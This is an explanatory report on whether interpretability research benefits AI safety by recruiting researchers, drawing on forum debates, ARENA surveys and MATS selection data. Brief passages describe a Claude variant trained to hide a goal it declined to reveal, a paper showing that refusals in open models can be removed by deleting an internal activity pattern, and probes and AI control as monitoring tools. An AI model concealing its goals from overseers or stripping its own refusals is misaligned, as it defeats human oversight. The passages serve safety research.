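# Does interpretability research help AI safety by attracting people and prestige?

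## The argument and where it came from

Interpretability is research into how a trained neural network produces its outputs, usually by examining the network's internal states. Engineers train a network by giving it many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs, so they can build a working system without knowing how it works. Some people in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, also value interpretability because they think it brings talented people into the field and earns the field respect from scientists and the public.

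### Interpretability and the field around it

One finding in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is easy to follow without mathematics. The researchers asked one of the company's Claude language models for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model could have reached the right answer, Austin, by memorising the whole question with its answer or by combining two separate facts. To find out which, the researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found features for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, connected to a separate concept, that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. A memorised answer should have stayed the same, so the model was using the intermediate step. Anthropic also said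 that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that a person needs several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

Mechanistic interpretability, the part of interpretability to which the Dallas experiment belongs, tries to identify the internal components and computations behind a model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the research, sets the ambitious goal of completely specifying what a network computes, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, a programmer's outline of a program. The review also lists a strong motivation towards AI safety as a distinguishing mark of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) helps explain why a technical field would be described partly by its motive. It describes four uses of the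 term. The narrowest technical use requires a claim about cause and effect, while a broader one covers any exploration of a model's internals. People also use the term for a cultural movement. Other researchers had been explaining neural networks for years, for example by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output, without belonging to that movement or sharing its concerns.

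Some AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Others work on evaluations, which test what a model can do and is inclined to do, or on governance, which covers laws, standards and company policy. They work at AI companies, non-profits and universities, and some entered the field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, or ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for technical work. Researchers define the field partly by contrast with "capabilities" research, their name for work that makes AI systems more powerful. Many of them argue about strategy on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Most of the sources for the recruitment argument are posts and comments on these forums, some written in an afternoon, and they should count only as informed opinion.

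### Direct and indirect value

Interpretability has direct value when its findings do some good, for example by changing how a company trains, tests or releases a model. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The variant tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but interpretability methods found features connected with it. A developer who found signs of a hidden goal before release could act on them.

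Indirect value is the good that interpretability research does by bringing people, prestige or attention to AI safety, regardless of how anyone uses its findings. For example, if a student takes up AI safety because they read about the Dallas experiment, and later writes testing rules for a regulator, the experiment has had indirect value even if it never made a model safer.

People discuss indirect help largely because they disagree about how much the research has helped directly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report "mounting concern" that much of it has had no practical impact. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University site, credits the study of attention (how a language model relates the words of a text to one another) with numerous fundamental improvements. People also disagree about the aim of the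 research. One proposal is to judge it by measured progress on safety-relevant tasks instead of by how much it explains, which *The pragmatic interpretability trap* attacks.

### Changing machine learning

An early version of the argument about attracting people appears in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with roughly the intellectual range of a human. Olah then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI, and Hubinger wrote the piece after long conversations with him. Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah later called it pretty accurate.

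Olah's main reasons for doing interpretability were its direct uses, which Hubinger lists in Olah's order of importance. First, developers could audit a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Second, they could design models deliberately, based on an understanding of why they work. Third, they could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. Fourth, they could use a model as a "microscope" by training it on data and looking inside to see what it had learned about the world, without ever letting it act. Olah thought this last use was the least likely to be competitive.

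Olah thought that changing the machine-learning profession would help with several of these aims. Researchers at the time mostly tried techniques until one set a record on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. He wanted a profession that valued understanding its models, and he wanted a large part of it to simply catalogue what models do. Hubinger gives two paths to such a profession. The first is for existing researchers to switch to interpretability and deliberate design. Olah had several reasons to think the work would appeal to them, but he also saw that careers in machine learning depended on a different type of paper, and he founded a journal, *Distill*, to address this. The second is for the field to produce new researchers, which Olah hoped to do by converting neuroscientists and systems biologists. Neuroscientists trace circuits and pathways in animal brains, and systems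 biologists do something similar with proteins. Olah expected their standards of evidence and their intuition for recurring patterns to carry over to artificial networks, even though the details differ.

Recruits in this plan adopt a more careful way of doing machine learning. They don't have to worry about catastrophic AI, or even have heard of AI safety, because the benefit comes from the models that a more careful profession would build. The argument therefore depends partly on interpretability's direct value, since interpretability must work well enough for people to design with it. Hubinger acknowledges this and says the main question is whether design based on understanding can beat automated methods that search for good designs without understanding them. If it cannot, this benefit disappears, although the benefit from auditing would remain.

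One of Olah's arguments depends less on technical success. He compared the profession to people who have only ever seen bridges made from heaps of wood and would not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they had seen somebody analyse a structure properly, they would notice when the analysis was missing. Similarly, partial success at understanding models could draw people's attention to what they still do not understand and make it look alarming.

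Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, included both strands in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). He listed 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability might reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, and credited Hubinger's account as the source of several. Two of the 19 are "cultural shifts" in the field. One is that researchers who understand their models better also better understand how those models fail. The other is that researchers who expect to understand their models notice how little they do, and here Nanda quotes the bridge analogy.

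No item on the list is about recruitment. The closest is a sub-point under threat models, or theories of how AI could go wrong. Nanda wrote that finding a real example of a model that had learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded would make it easier to convince sceptics and "maybe get more people to work on it". He was describing people persuaded by a discovery, not attracted to interpretability as a job. Nanda also asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments. Interpretability as a force-multiplier on other alignment research came first, and the cultural shifts came fourteenth and sixteenth of 19. He called these ratings off-the-cuff and told readers not to take them seriously. He also wrote the whole post in one to three hours, so the absence of recruitment proves little, although he was well connected and had set out in March 2022 to list every argument he had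 heard.

### Recruiting people

The recruitment argument became explicit the following year, in a dispute about secrecy. AI safety people on Twitter worried that interpretability research had led to a capabilities advance, a new language model design called H3. This worry partly prompted *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), as one of its two writers recalled in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3.

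The post on publishing lists five reasons to make results public, including that publication is "a form of movement building". If interpretability papers appear regularly at machine-learning conferences and on preprint servers, people outside alignment are more likely to notice the field and take an interest in it. Two overlapping reasons are that openness lets newcomers build on existing work and that publications give researchers and organisations legitimacy. The post adds that interpretability "might be especially well-suited for fieldbuilding", but only in passing, as one of several conditions under which publishing would be worth some risk, and it gives no figures for how many people such papers had brought in.

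A mathematician at the University of Melbourne made the case more forcefully in the comments on the post. He doubted that alignment research could speed up by several orders of magnitude without "co-opting" academics and students in computer science, mathematics and physics, and he said this was already happening, among his own students and others. His colleagues were publishing many papers that AI safety people might call capabilities work. If he persuaded them to try interpretability or alignment, he said, they would do it because it was interesting or likely to be high status, and they would drift towards topics useful for both safety and capabilities. He considered that better than what they were already doing, and favoured recruiting academics aggressively "into alignment and interpretability". His phrase groups the two fields together, though someone can enter interpretability without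 entering alignment.

A few months later, in August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. One section title, however, named outreach, with a question mark, as his best theory of impact so far. Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France, wrote that interpretability is a highly engaging introduction to AI research and that he used it in his own classes. He compared it to a honeypot for junior researchers and said it was very successful at recruiting technical people. But he added that the recruits "would probably be better off doing something else than interp" unless they had an unusual gift for it.

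Another of Segerie's reservations was that he already had enough interpretability material for ten hours of class and saw no need for more. If that is right, the striking results that already exist are enough to attract people, and another paper would bring in hardly anyone new, even if interpretability has attracted many people so far. To justify new research posts with this argument, an advocate has to show that new results keep attracting people, or that newcomers need an active field with mentors and jobs. Both are plausible, but Segerie's observation about his classes doesn't support either of them.

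When Segerie later reviewed his post, he had grown more hopeful about the direct value of the research. He still leaned towards yes on outreach, a label he used for confidence between 70 and 90 per cent, but he had some doubts. He based this view mostly on anecdotes from teaching.

AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* but did not take up the outreach argument. He defended interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was reason enough to recommend it. He explained its popularity differently, saying that people work on it mainly because they see no equally promising alternative. This matters for recruitment because people who choose interpretability for that reason are already in AI safety, or close to it, and are deciding between its branches.

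### Different claims with different tests

These writers make at least three claims. Olah wanted to change how machine learning is done. The Melbourne mathematician wanted more academics working on interpretability and alignment, and didn't much mind which they chose. Segerie cared about AI safety as a whole, and saw interpretability as a way into the field that people should often move on from.

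The same career can count as a success under one claim and a failure under another. A neuroscientist might join a university interpretability group and do careful work there for twenty years without ever thinking about AI risk. She is the kind of person Olah's second path was meant to produce, and interpretability gains from her work, but AI safety gains only if other people use her findings. A physics student who spends one summer on interpretability, gets bored and moves to evaluations is a loss to interpretability, but quite possibly the best outcome Segerie could hope for. A head count of interpretability researchers would include the neuroscientist but not the student.

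Some evidence suggests that people's opinions of interpretability and of AI safety can change separately. A former organiser of ARENA, replying to Segerie, said that participants had come away with mixed views of mechanistic interpretability, some more favourable and some less, but had become "much more uniformly" positive about technical AI safety research overall. This fits the idea that interpretability can bring people into the wider field of AI safety. But the evidence is thin, because the organiser gave no numbers, the participants had already chosen an AI safety course, and the comment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the interpretability material and how much from spending several weeks among people who care about AI safety.

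Companies also recruit. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* offered what he called a more cynical hypothesis, that AI companies fund safety research partly to attract talent and to look responsible to regulators and intellectuals. A gifted engineer might join a company because she admires its interpretability team, then spend her time making its models more powerful. Interpretability would have attracted her, but AI safety would have gained nothing, and many people in the field would think it had lost something.

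### The chain of links

The version of the argument about AI safety as a whole would, if true, support interpretability most, because it could hold even if the research had little direct value. It requires that interpretability attracts people who would not otherwise have come to AI safety, that they stay, and that they do valuable work. Each further condition excludes some of the people attracted, so interpretability could draw many people and still add very little valuable work to the field.

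Attraction is the easiest link in the chain to observe. Organisers can count applications, and conferences can count papers. One could also, at least in principle, count entrants, defined here as people whose first AI safety work is in interpretability.

It is much harder to find out whether they would have come anyway. A counterfactual entrant is someone who would not have worked on AI safety without interpretability. A diverted entrant would have gone into another kind of AI safety work, such as evaluations or governance. The two look the same on a programme's list of participants. Diverted entrants do not add to the size of the field, and if Segerie is right that many would do better elsewhere, each diversion may be a loss to the field. Entrants who leave capabilities research complicate the question further because, on the Melbourne mathematician's view, part of the gain comes from what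 they stop publishing.

Retention is the share of entrants still working on AI safety after a stated time. It includes people who have left interpretability for other AI safety work. Counting only the people who remain in interpretability would miss them, and would wrongly include anyone who continues to study neural networks with no connection to safety.

The last link, valuable work, can depend on the direct value of interpretability, which is disputed. If the recruits stay in interpretability, their contribution is worth only as much as other interpretability work, so a sceptic about the direct record has no reason to be impressed by more people doing it. To persuade that sceptic, a fair number of recruits must move on to work the sceptic values, and must do so soon enough and well enough to make up for the time they spent getting there. Someone who already believes in the direct value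 can accept recruits who never leave, but for that person recruitment only adds to a case they already accept.

Standing and publicity may both contribute to the first link. Standing means acceptance by academics, such as papers at respected conferences and supervisors who will take on a student. The post on publishing suggests that mechanistic interpretability suits academic venues especially well because it is less speculative than other AI safety work and overlaps with established subjects. The Melbourne mathematician's colleagues would apparently respond to status as readily as to an interesting problem. Another commenter objected that seeking prestige from capabilities researchers is "drinking from a poisoned well", since they will give most of it to whatever helps them build more powerful systems faster. On that view, standing can attract people while also pulling the research away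 from safety.

Segerie also thought interpretability was useful for publicity, which reaches people who will never read a conference paper. His examples include Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and Segerie recommended the example for showing technical audiences that such a model does more than parrot its training text. Publicity and standing could also do good without recruiting anyone, for instance if a government minister took the field's warnings more seriously because scientists respected the field. Counting the people who enter the field would not measure this benefit.

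## Why interpretability attracts newcomers

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives three reasons Olah expected a good interpretability field to appeal to researchers. First, few companies can train the largest models, and interpretability gave everyone else a way to stay relevant without much computing power. Second, Olah thought much of the easy work was still undone, so impressive results should come fairly easily over the next few years. Third, the work suited traditional scientific virtues, which motivate many people.

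He could also offer neuroscientists and systems biologists funding, the chance to publish new findings, and much easier experiments. A researcher can record everything that happens inside an artificial network, run it as slowly as they like, and change one part to see what happens. Even Segerie agreed that this gives far more control than a brain scan.

AI risk plays little part in Segerie's account of how he got into interpretability. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and entered the field without asking too many questions.

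### The cost of starting

Beginners usually work on small models whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. A common choice is GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which runs on an ordinary laptop. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude this way, so newcomers cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on the original model, but they can study plenty of other questions. Organisers sometimes pay for extra computing power, as when ARENA (2025) offered each team $400 of cloud credits for a weekend event on interpretability.

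Software and teaching are free too. TransformerLens, a software library, lets a user record and alter the activity inside a language model with a few lines of code. ARENA runs a course that teaches the library, and it puts the exercises online. One participant in the spring 2025 course said they could have gone through the material alone, though with much more effort.

New researchers often struggle to find a question of the right size, and organisers help with this as well. ARENA's partner for the weekend event was Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, short events where teams produce a piece of research or software. An early invitation, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, suggested finding new ways to visualise features, summarising existing research, or studying how well people understand explanations of a model's outputs. It also linked to the results of the previous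 hackathon to show what people could do in a weekend. A later event, the *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, welcomed people completely new to AI safety.

Ease of entry can't be the whole explanation, because evaluations are at least as easy to start. A beginner can test a model by sending it questions over the internet, without seeing its internals. After ARENA's course of May and June 2026, participants estimated that they would have needed 1.3 weeks to learn the evaluations material on their own, compared with 2.4 weeks for the material on interpretability and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Yet nine of the 26 named the interpretability week as their favourite part of the course, and only one named evaluations.

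Their comments suggest why. They often found the evaluations exercises less polished, with less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes one evaluation better than another. An interpretability exercise usually has a more definite answer, which a beginner can often check within minutes.

### A first project

The 2026 course began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. One participant spent a day that week building GPT-2 from scratch and felt they had learned months' worth of material in a few hours. The next week covered transformers and interpretability, and participants reproduced the main results of published papers.

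In one standard exercise, a beginner gives a language model a string of random words followed by an exact copy of it. The model cannot predict the words the first time, because they are random, but many models predict the copy well, and the beginner has to find out how. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and the software can draw a grid for each head showing where it gets its information. A few grids have a clear diagonal stripe. Their heads, called induction heads, get information at each word in the copy from the word that followed it the first time, which is the word the model needs to predict next. The beginner can then switch one off and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

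Another exercise on the syllabus uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". To measure how strongly it prefers the right name, the beginner subtracts its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". She then writes a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". She runs the model on this second sentence, but replaces the activity of one attention head with the activity she recorded from the first. If the model now leans back towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information about who should receive the drink. Researchers call this method activation patching, and they often express its effect as a fraction:

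effect = (patched score − second score) / (first score − second score)

Suppose the first sentence scores 3, the second scores −3, and the patched run scores 0. The effect is 3 divided by 6, so this head has restored half of the original preference. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and a short program can test them all in minutes to find which ones matter for this task.

For a final project, a small team might check whether the same heads matter in a different model, or whether the result holds when the wording changes. Other teams repeat a published result from start to finish. A participant in the spring 2025 course was pleased to have reproduced many of the results on Othello-GPT, the small model trained on board-game moves.

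The work is still demanding. In 2026 several participants found the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the course, and some got through only about half of the material. But beginners get rewards early and often, and these can mislead them. Segerie remembered spending five hours on induction heads and related ideas and feeling that he understood far more than he did. He also thought that a proper explanation of the Mary-and-John result would take a three-hour video, and noted that the result covers only a single word and does not explain why the model considers those two names. He said researchers chose to study induction heads because they were easy to study. A small question with a clear answer makes a good first project, but it may lead a beginner to overestimate how much of a large model anyone can explain.

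### The figures from 2023

Segerie cited figures to support his claim that interpretability attracts newcomers. Fourteen of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons had drawn 3.12 times as many participants as its other events. He added that the students at the last three ML4Good boot camps, short AI safety courses he was involved in, had all started out interested in interpretability.

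The organiser who ran that round of ARENA replied that the projects were a poor guide to what participants wanted to do with their careers. The projects were meant to build engineering skill and give people practice in group work, and the organisers had not originally planned to push for safety topics. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to improve their engineering while getting a feel for safety research. The course raised participants' opinion of technical safety research more uniformly than their interest in interpretability, which did not increase for everyone. The organiser was not hostile to interpretability, and has since joined Neel Nanda's interpretability stream at MATS.

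The syllabus supports this reply. ARENA's 2023 course ran from 22 May to 30 June and covered neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and training at scale. It did not cover evaluations, which later got their own week. Interpretability was the natural choice for participants who wanted to apply what they had just learned to a safety question, so the 14 projects partly reflect what the organisers chose to teach.

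The hackathon ratio is harder to explain away, but it is less precise than it looks. Apart Research's early events were small, so one popular event could change the average a lot. A December hackathon on testing AI systems, for example, drew 34 participants and 11 projects. Interpretability events may also have had better publicity or better dates. The ratio is reasonable evidence that interpretability was popular with Apart's audience in 2023, but weak evidence of how much more popular it was than other topics.

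### Preferences in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent figures come from surveys at the end of four ARENA courses, 5.0 and 6.0 in 2025 and 7.0 and 8.0 in 2026. The organisers asked participants to name their favourite part of the course.

| Course | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Basics | Final project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
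| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Interpretability was the most popular choice, or tied for it, in three of the four courses, and reinforcement learning narrowly beat it in the other. Of the 110 participants, 40 (36 per cent) chose interpretability and nine chose evaluations. Interpretability's share was 29 per cent in spring 2025, 30 per cent that autumn, 52 per cent in early 2026 and 35 per cent in the summer. Even if the true share were 36 per cent throughout, the share in a group of 28 would typically differ from it by about nine percentage points by chance. The table therefore shows no sign of a decline, and the jump in early 2026 is weak evidence of a rise.

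These votes are not comparable with the 14 projects out of 16, because someone can enjoy the interpretability week most and then build an evaluation for their final project. Some of the votes may also be for building a transformer, which is part of the same week and which one participant in 2026 called some of the best material.

A few comments suggest that interest in interpretability may be declining. In autumn 2025, some participants who found the course too short wanted two weeks of interpretability instead of one. By summer 2026, one participant asked whether the course should emphasize it less because industry priorities were shifting. The most common requests for new material in 2026 were for programming with AI agents, attacking models to expose their faults, supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, and deeper coverage of AI control, which tries to keep a model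 from doing damage even if it is not trustworthy. But these requests may not reflect less interest in interpretability, since people ask for what a course lacks and this one already had plenty of it.

Interpretability has also become easier to combine with these subjects. ARENA's newer material includes linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that applies such lightweight tools to concrete safety problems and gives up on reverse-engineering the whole model. A beginner who trains a probe to detect lying is doing interpretability and also building a tool that could monitor a model in use. If many newcomers take this route, counts by topic will depend heavily on how organisers label the work.

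Hackathons on subjects other than interpretability have grown considerably. By November 2025, Apart Research (2025) had counted more than 5,000 participants across 45 events on all topics, an average of over 110 per event. It advertised more than 500 participants for its *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, held in January 2026. That figure was not a head count, but the organisers evidently expected a large crowd. AI Safety México, which ran local sites for another Apart hackathon, reported projects on governance, safety evaluation and security from people with almost no experience of safety research.

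So interpretability's appeal has not clearly weakened among people who take courses like ARENA. Outside such courses, newcomers have more ways to start than they did in 2023, and Segerie's three-to-one ratio may well be out of date.

### Popularity inside the field

Most of these figures describe people who had already found AI safety. ARENA advertises mainly through channels that reach people with some knowledge of the field, and selects participants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety. Eight of the 26 people on the summer 2026 course came from AI safety work or fellowships. Before the course began, participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at an average of 7.4 out of 10. Their votes for interpretability are evidence of which branch of the field they enjoy, but not of whether they would have stayed away without it. Interpretability may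 have drawn some of them in years earlier, through an article or a talk, but asking about their favourite week would not reveal that.

Applications to ARENA rose from about 280 for the autumn 2025 course to 571 for the summer 2026 course. The summer group included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, the kind of scientists from other fields Olah had hoped to recruit. But the course also taught reinforcement learning and evaluations, so the increase cannot be attributed to interpretability.

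The same problem affects open research programmes. EleutherAI, a group that does AI research in public, expected about 100 applications for a summer programme whose 12 projects included some on mechanistic interpretability. It received more than 500 and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. Many people evidently want a research project with a low barrier to entry, and interpretability readily provides them, but other subjects might have attracted just as many people.

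Hackathons come closer to reaching outsiders. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a Colombian site where 33 people came on the first day. Most of the 25 who submitted a report had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, and two of those nine had never encountered it. The event's theme was AI safety in general, so it drew beginners without relying on interpretability.

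A better test would be to advertise two similar hackathons, one on interpretability and one on evaluations, to students at the same universities. The organisers would count only sign-ups from people with no earlier contact with AI safety, and ask them what they would have done that weekend otherwise.

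## How training programmes turn interest into researchers

Someone who enjoys a weekend hackathon still has a lot to learn before they can do useful research, including how to choose a question, notice when an experiment has failed and write up the result. Most people learn this from a more experienced researcher. At MATS, an AI safety programme, fellows (formerly called scholars) work full-time with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. *Summer 2026* describes MATS's largest cohort so far, with 120 places and 100 mentors. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power and free housing.

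### Applying to MATS

Applicants first fill in a general form, which takes one or two hours according to *Applying to MATS*, and choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or governance. Most interpretability falls under the empirical track. Those who pass this stage can apply to as many streams as they like. Each stream has its own research theme and one or more mentors, who may ask for a coding test, a trial piece of work or an interview.

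Until 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026 MATS scored all applicants centrally first, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results. It belongs to a set of unsigned, apparently internal analyses on a separate website. Their commentary sometimes contradicts their tables, so the counts deserve more trust than the conclusions. For example, the stated conclusion in one is that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but in the table above it that share falls from 44 to 35 per cent.

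Of 2,203 applicants to MATS, 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. After a second round of automatic scoring, 804 applied to streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would take, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

For the empirical track, the second round combined three scores:

total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

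MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A biologist who scored 9 for research skills but whose experience counted as distant would end up with 5.4, below a machine-learning student who scored 6 and had directly relevant experience. The formula therefore puts the scientists from other fields whom Olah hoped to recruit at a disadvantage.

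Mathematicians and physicists have a better chance with interpretability mentors, if their applications reach them. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares the applicants whom mentors ranked with those they passed over. Mathematical ability was the best predictor of success with interpretability streams, ahead of research skills, but it made little difference in streams on evaluations or AI control. Yet mathematics made up only 7 per cent of the central score. The comparison is rough, because interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people.

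Applicants also need some tangible research output in practice, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. (MATS sponsors the podcast.) So most people reach MATS after a first project, and whatever attracted them to AI safety usually did so earlier.

### Neel Nanda's stream

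Neel Nanda, who listed the arguments for interpretability in 2022, now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also runs a large interpretability stream at MATS and selects his scholars separately. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* gives his deadline for the winter 2026 cohort, which fell at about the time applications to the other streams opened.

Nanda asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He wanted a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and clear writing, and said his ideal application would teach him something new. An applicant might, for example, train a probe to detect false statements, then check whether it just reacts to words like "not". Nanda encouraged applicants to use AI tools and accepted people from any background.

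He planned to invite about 32 applicants to a paid, five-week online phase. They would spend the first three weeks studying part-time, trying short projects and meeting possible partners, and the last two working full-time in pairs on a piece of research. He would then choose about eight people, mainly based on that work, for 12 weeks in Berkeley. There each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. With four pairs, he would spend six hours a week in these meetings.

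Nanda can supervise this way because he mostly contributes judgement. He helps scholars choose a problem, decide when to abandon it, and design an experiment that would rule out other explanations. He thinks these skills take a long time to learn, because feedback comes slowly, but very little time to use. The scholars do the coding and most of the daily work.

In four recent cohorts he took 33 people. Nine were machine-learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven were undergraduates, and five were former software engineers. The rest included two financial traders, a physicist and a neuroscientist. Five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had little experience of mechanistic interpretability. The stream can turn people from outside the field into interpretability researchers, but some of them may already have been committed to AI safety or heading into another branch of it.

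The MATS page *Neel Nanda* puts the number of scholars Nanda has worked with at about 60 in one place and the number of alumni at about 50 in another. By August 2025 he had supervised more than 30 papers through MATS and counted 15 papers at top conferences. He said almost all his recent scholars had been joint first authors of a conference paper, though many of the 30-plus papers had not yet finished peer review.

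One of these papers showed that anyone with access to the internals of an open language model can cheaply stop it refusing harmful requests by removing a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. According to Nanda, the result prompted projects at several leading AI companies, including work at Meta on a fix. Other scholars found basic flaws in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, and a later project mostly fixed them.

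The online phase also helps people who don't reach Berkeley. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now has his own stream, planned to interview people from the 2026 online phase whom Nanda couldn't take.

### From project to paper

All MATS scholars spend the main programme on a research project. Halfway through they usually submit a plan that explains which danger from AI the project addresses and how the results could reduce it. At the end they present their work to other scholars and to researchers from outside the programme.

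Ten weeks is often too short to finish a paper. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought that 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. At the end of the programme, however, more than 60 per cent of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

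Many scholars therefore apply for an extension, which now lasts six to 12 months. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied after the winter 2023–24 cohort, based partly on their mentors' support and whether they had raised money elsewhere. In recent cohorts it has accepted about 80 per cent of applicants for extensions. Nanda's scholars can take well over a year to get from application to finished paper. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

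Some scholars would have worked on AI safety without the programme. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done that winter if MATS had not existed. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done alignment research on their own, 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor, and 21 per cent said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. These answers help to estimate what MATS adds, but they do not show how many scholars came because of interpretability.

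### Interpretability's share of the programme

Different reports measure interpretability's share of MATS in different ways.

| Cohort | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects on mechanistic interpretability | about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations on mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations on any interpretability | 52% |
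| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams on interpretability, excluding Nanda's | 24% (8 of 34) |

The summer 2023 figure, from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, is best compared with the 37 per cent a few months later. So mechanistic interpretability's share rose sharply between those two cohorts. The 2026 figure is harder to compare with the others because it counts streams, which vary in size. It also leaves out Nanda's stream, which would raise the share, and streams on subjects such as governance, which would lower it.

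After winter 2023–24, MATS decided it had too much mechanistic interpretability and planned to give more places to evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (supervising AI on hard-to-check tasks). It could do this because it chooses mentors first, then selects scholars to suit them. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that for winter 2024–25, interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of mentor applicants, while the opposite was true of evaluations and of oversight and control. Interpretability's share of scholars was still somewhat higher than its share of mentors. A fall in these shares may therefore reflect MATS's choices rather than applicants losing interest.

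The number of people working on interpretability can rise even when its share falls, because

interpretability scholars = places × interpretability share

If the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24 were divided among topics in the same proportions as their presentations, about 33 of them (52 per cent) worked on interpretability. In a cohort of 120, a share of 27.5 per cent would also give 33 scholars. A share of 30 per cent would give 36, even though the share had fallen by 22 percentage points.

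For summer 2026, MATS made offers to two thirds of the people whom mentors ranked. If the same fraction applied to the 41 people ranked by interpretability mentors, about 27 got offers. Another eight in Nanda's stream would make 35, or 28 per cent of the 126 offers. The true number could be lower, because some of those ranked by interpretability mentors may have joined other streams. On this rough estimate, interpretability's share roughly halved while the number of people hardly changed.

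The yearly number has probably risen, because MATS now runs more cohorts. It ran winter and summer cohorts in 2026, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced another for September to December.

The definition of interpretability has changed too, so some work in an interpretability stream would have counted as something else in 2023. Since mid-2024 Nanda has moved towards pragmatic interpretability, and his scholars may now study a model by reading and altering its written reasoning, without looking at its internals.

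### The growth in applications

In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Growth appears slower in the counts for individual cohorts, which rose nearly fivefold between summer 2023 and summer 2026. MATS had 461 applicants in summer 2023. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, including a few duplicates.

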